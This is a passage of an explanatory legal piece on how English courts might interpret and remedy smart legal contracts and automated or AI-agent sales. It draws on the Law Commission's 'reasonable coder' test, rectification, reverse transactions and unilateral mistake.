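But the program could also pay the seller before the buyer has received anything, because the carrier's system might record chairs as delivered when they reach a depot. The seller could argue that the contract means whatever the code does. Arya (2021), in *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts*, explains why the Commission rejected that approach. Code can behave in ways that neither party intended, so a judge should ask what a person who understands code would take it to mean, given what the parties knew when they made the contract. The Commission calls this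 the "reasonable coder" test. An expert would probably read "delivered" as "delivered to the buyer", which would put the seller in breach.

Once the court has decided what the code means, ordinary damages are available. The other remedies need some adjustment, especially if the program runs on a distributed ledger, a shared record that nobody can easily alter. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*, the Commission had these suggestions:

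- **Correcting the contract.** Courts can correct a written contract that does not record what the parties agreed, which lawyers call rectification. For code, a judge could order the parties to run a revised program that overrides the original.
- **Undoing a transaction.** Instead of erasing the record, a judge could order an "equal and opposite" second transaction, in which the goods and money go back.
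- **Ending the contract after a breach.** The program may keep running even though the injured party has validly ended the contract, so the parties should build in a way to stop it.

The Law Commission admitted that courts might have to be "flexible and creative" in giving effect to rescission and rectification, in a passage quoted in Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says*. Taylor Wessing (2022), a law firm, accepts that an order to run new code would not be rectification in the traditional sense but thinks it could have the same practical effect. But Forsters' *No statutory reform needed for smart legal contracts* (2021) suggests that injunctions may suit these contracts so badly that the parties have to accept money instead.

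A reverse transaction does not fully undo a sale, whereas in an ordinary rescission the law can treat the sale as if it had never happened. If a program had transferred ownership of the $4 chairs to the buyer, and a second transaction returned them a month later, the ledger would show that the buyer had owned them in between. Norton Rose Fulbright warns that this could affect tax, or cause one of the parties to default on another contract. The problem grows if other programs acted on the first transfer, for example by lending the buyer money against the chairs.

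The Commission also considered contracts that computers agree on without human involvement. It thought judges would need to adapt the rules on unilateral mistake by clarifying whose knowledge counts, when that person must have had it, and what kind of knowledge is enough. These questions divided the judges in *Quoine*, and the Commission left them to the courts. It did not regard a computer program as an agent in law, which fits its general approach of applying existing contract rules to the people who use the software.

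The Commission's advice is useful for programs that follow fixed conditions, but it deals less directly with AI agents that can bargain and change their plans. If the seller's agent chose the $4 price itself, the code contains no price for an expert to interpret. The agent's messages are in ordinary language, and a court would interpret them like emails from a salesperson.

Fast performance makes rescission harder. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that disputes about automated contracts are likely to reach a court only after the transaction has happened. Clifford Chance (2021) argues that instant performance is useful only if the transaction remains valid when someone later challenges the contract. Otherwise, the next person to receive the money or goods could not rely on keeping them.

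In fast markets, it is often better to leave the transfer alone and order whoever gained from the mistake to pay its value. Chairs are easier to return, and a mistaken shipment is easier to stop. The program could wait a day before releasing the buyer's payment and telling the warehouse to ship, giving an employee time to notice the mistaken $4 price.
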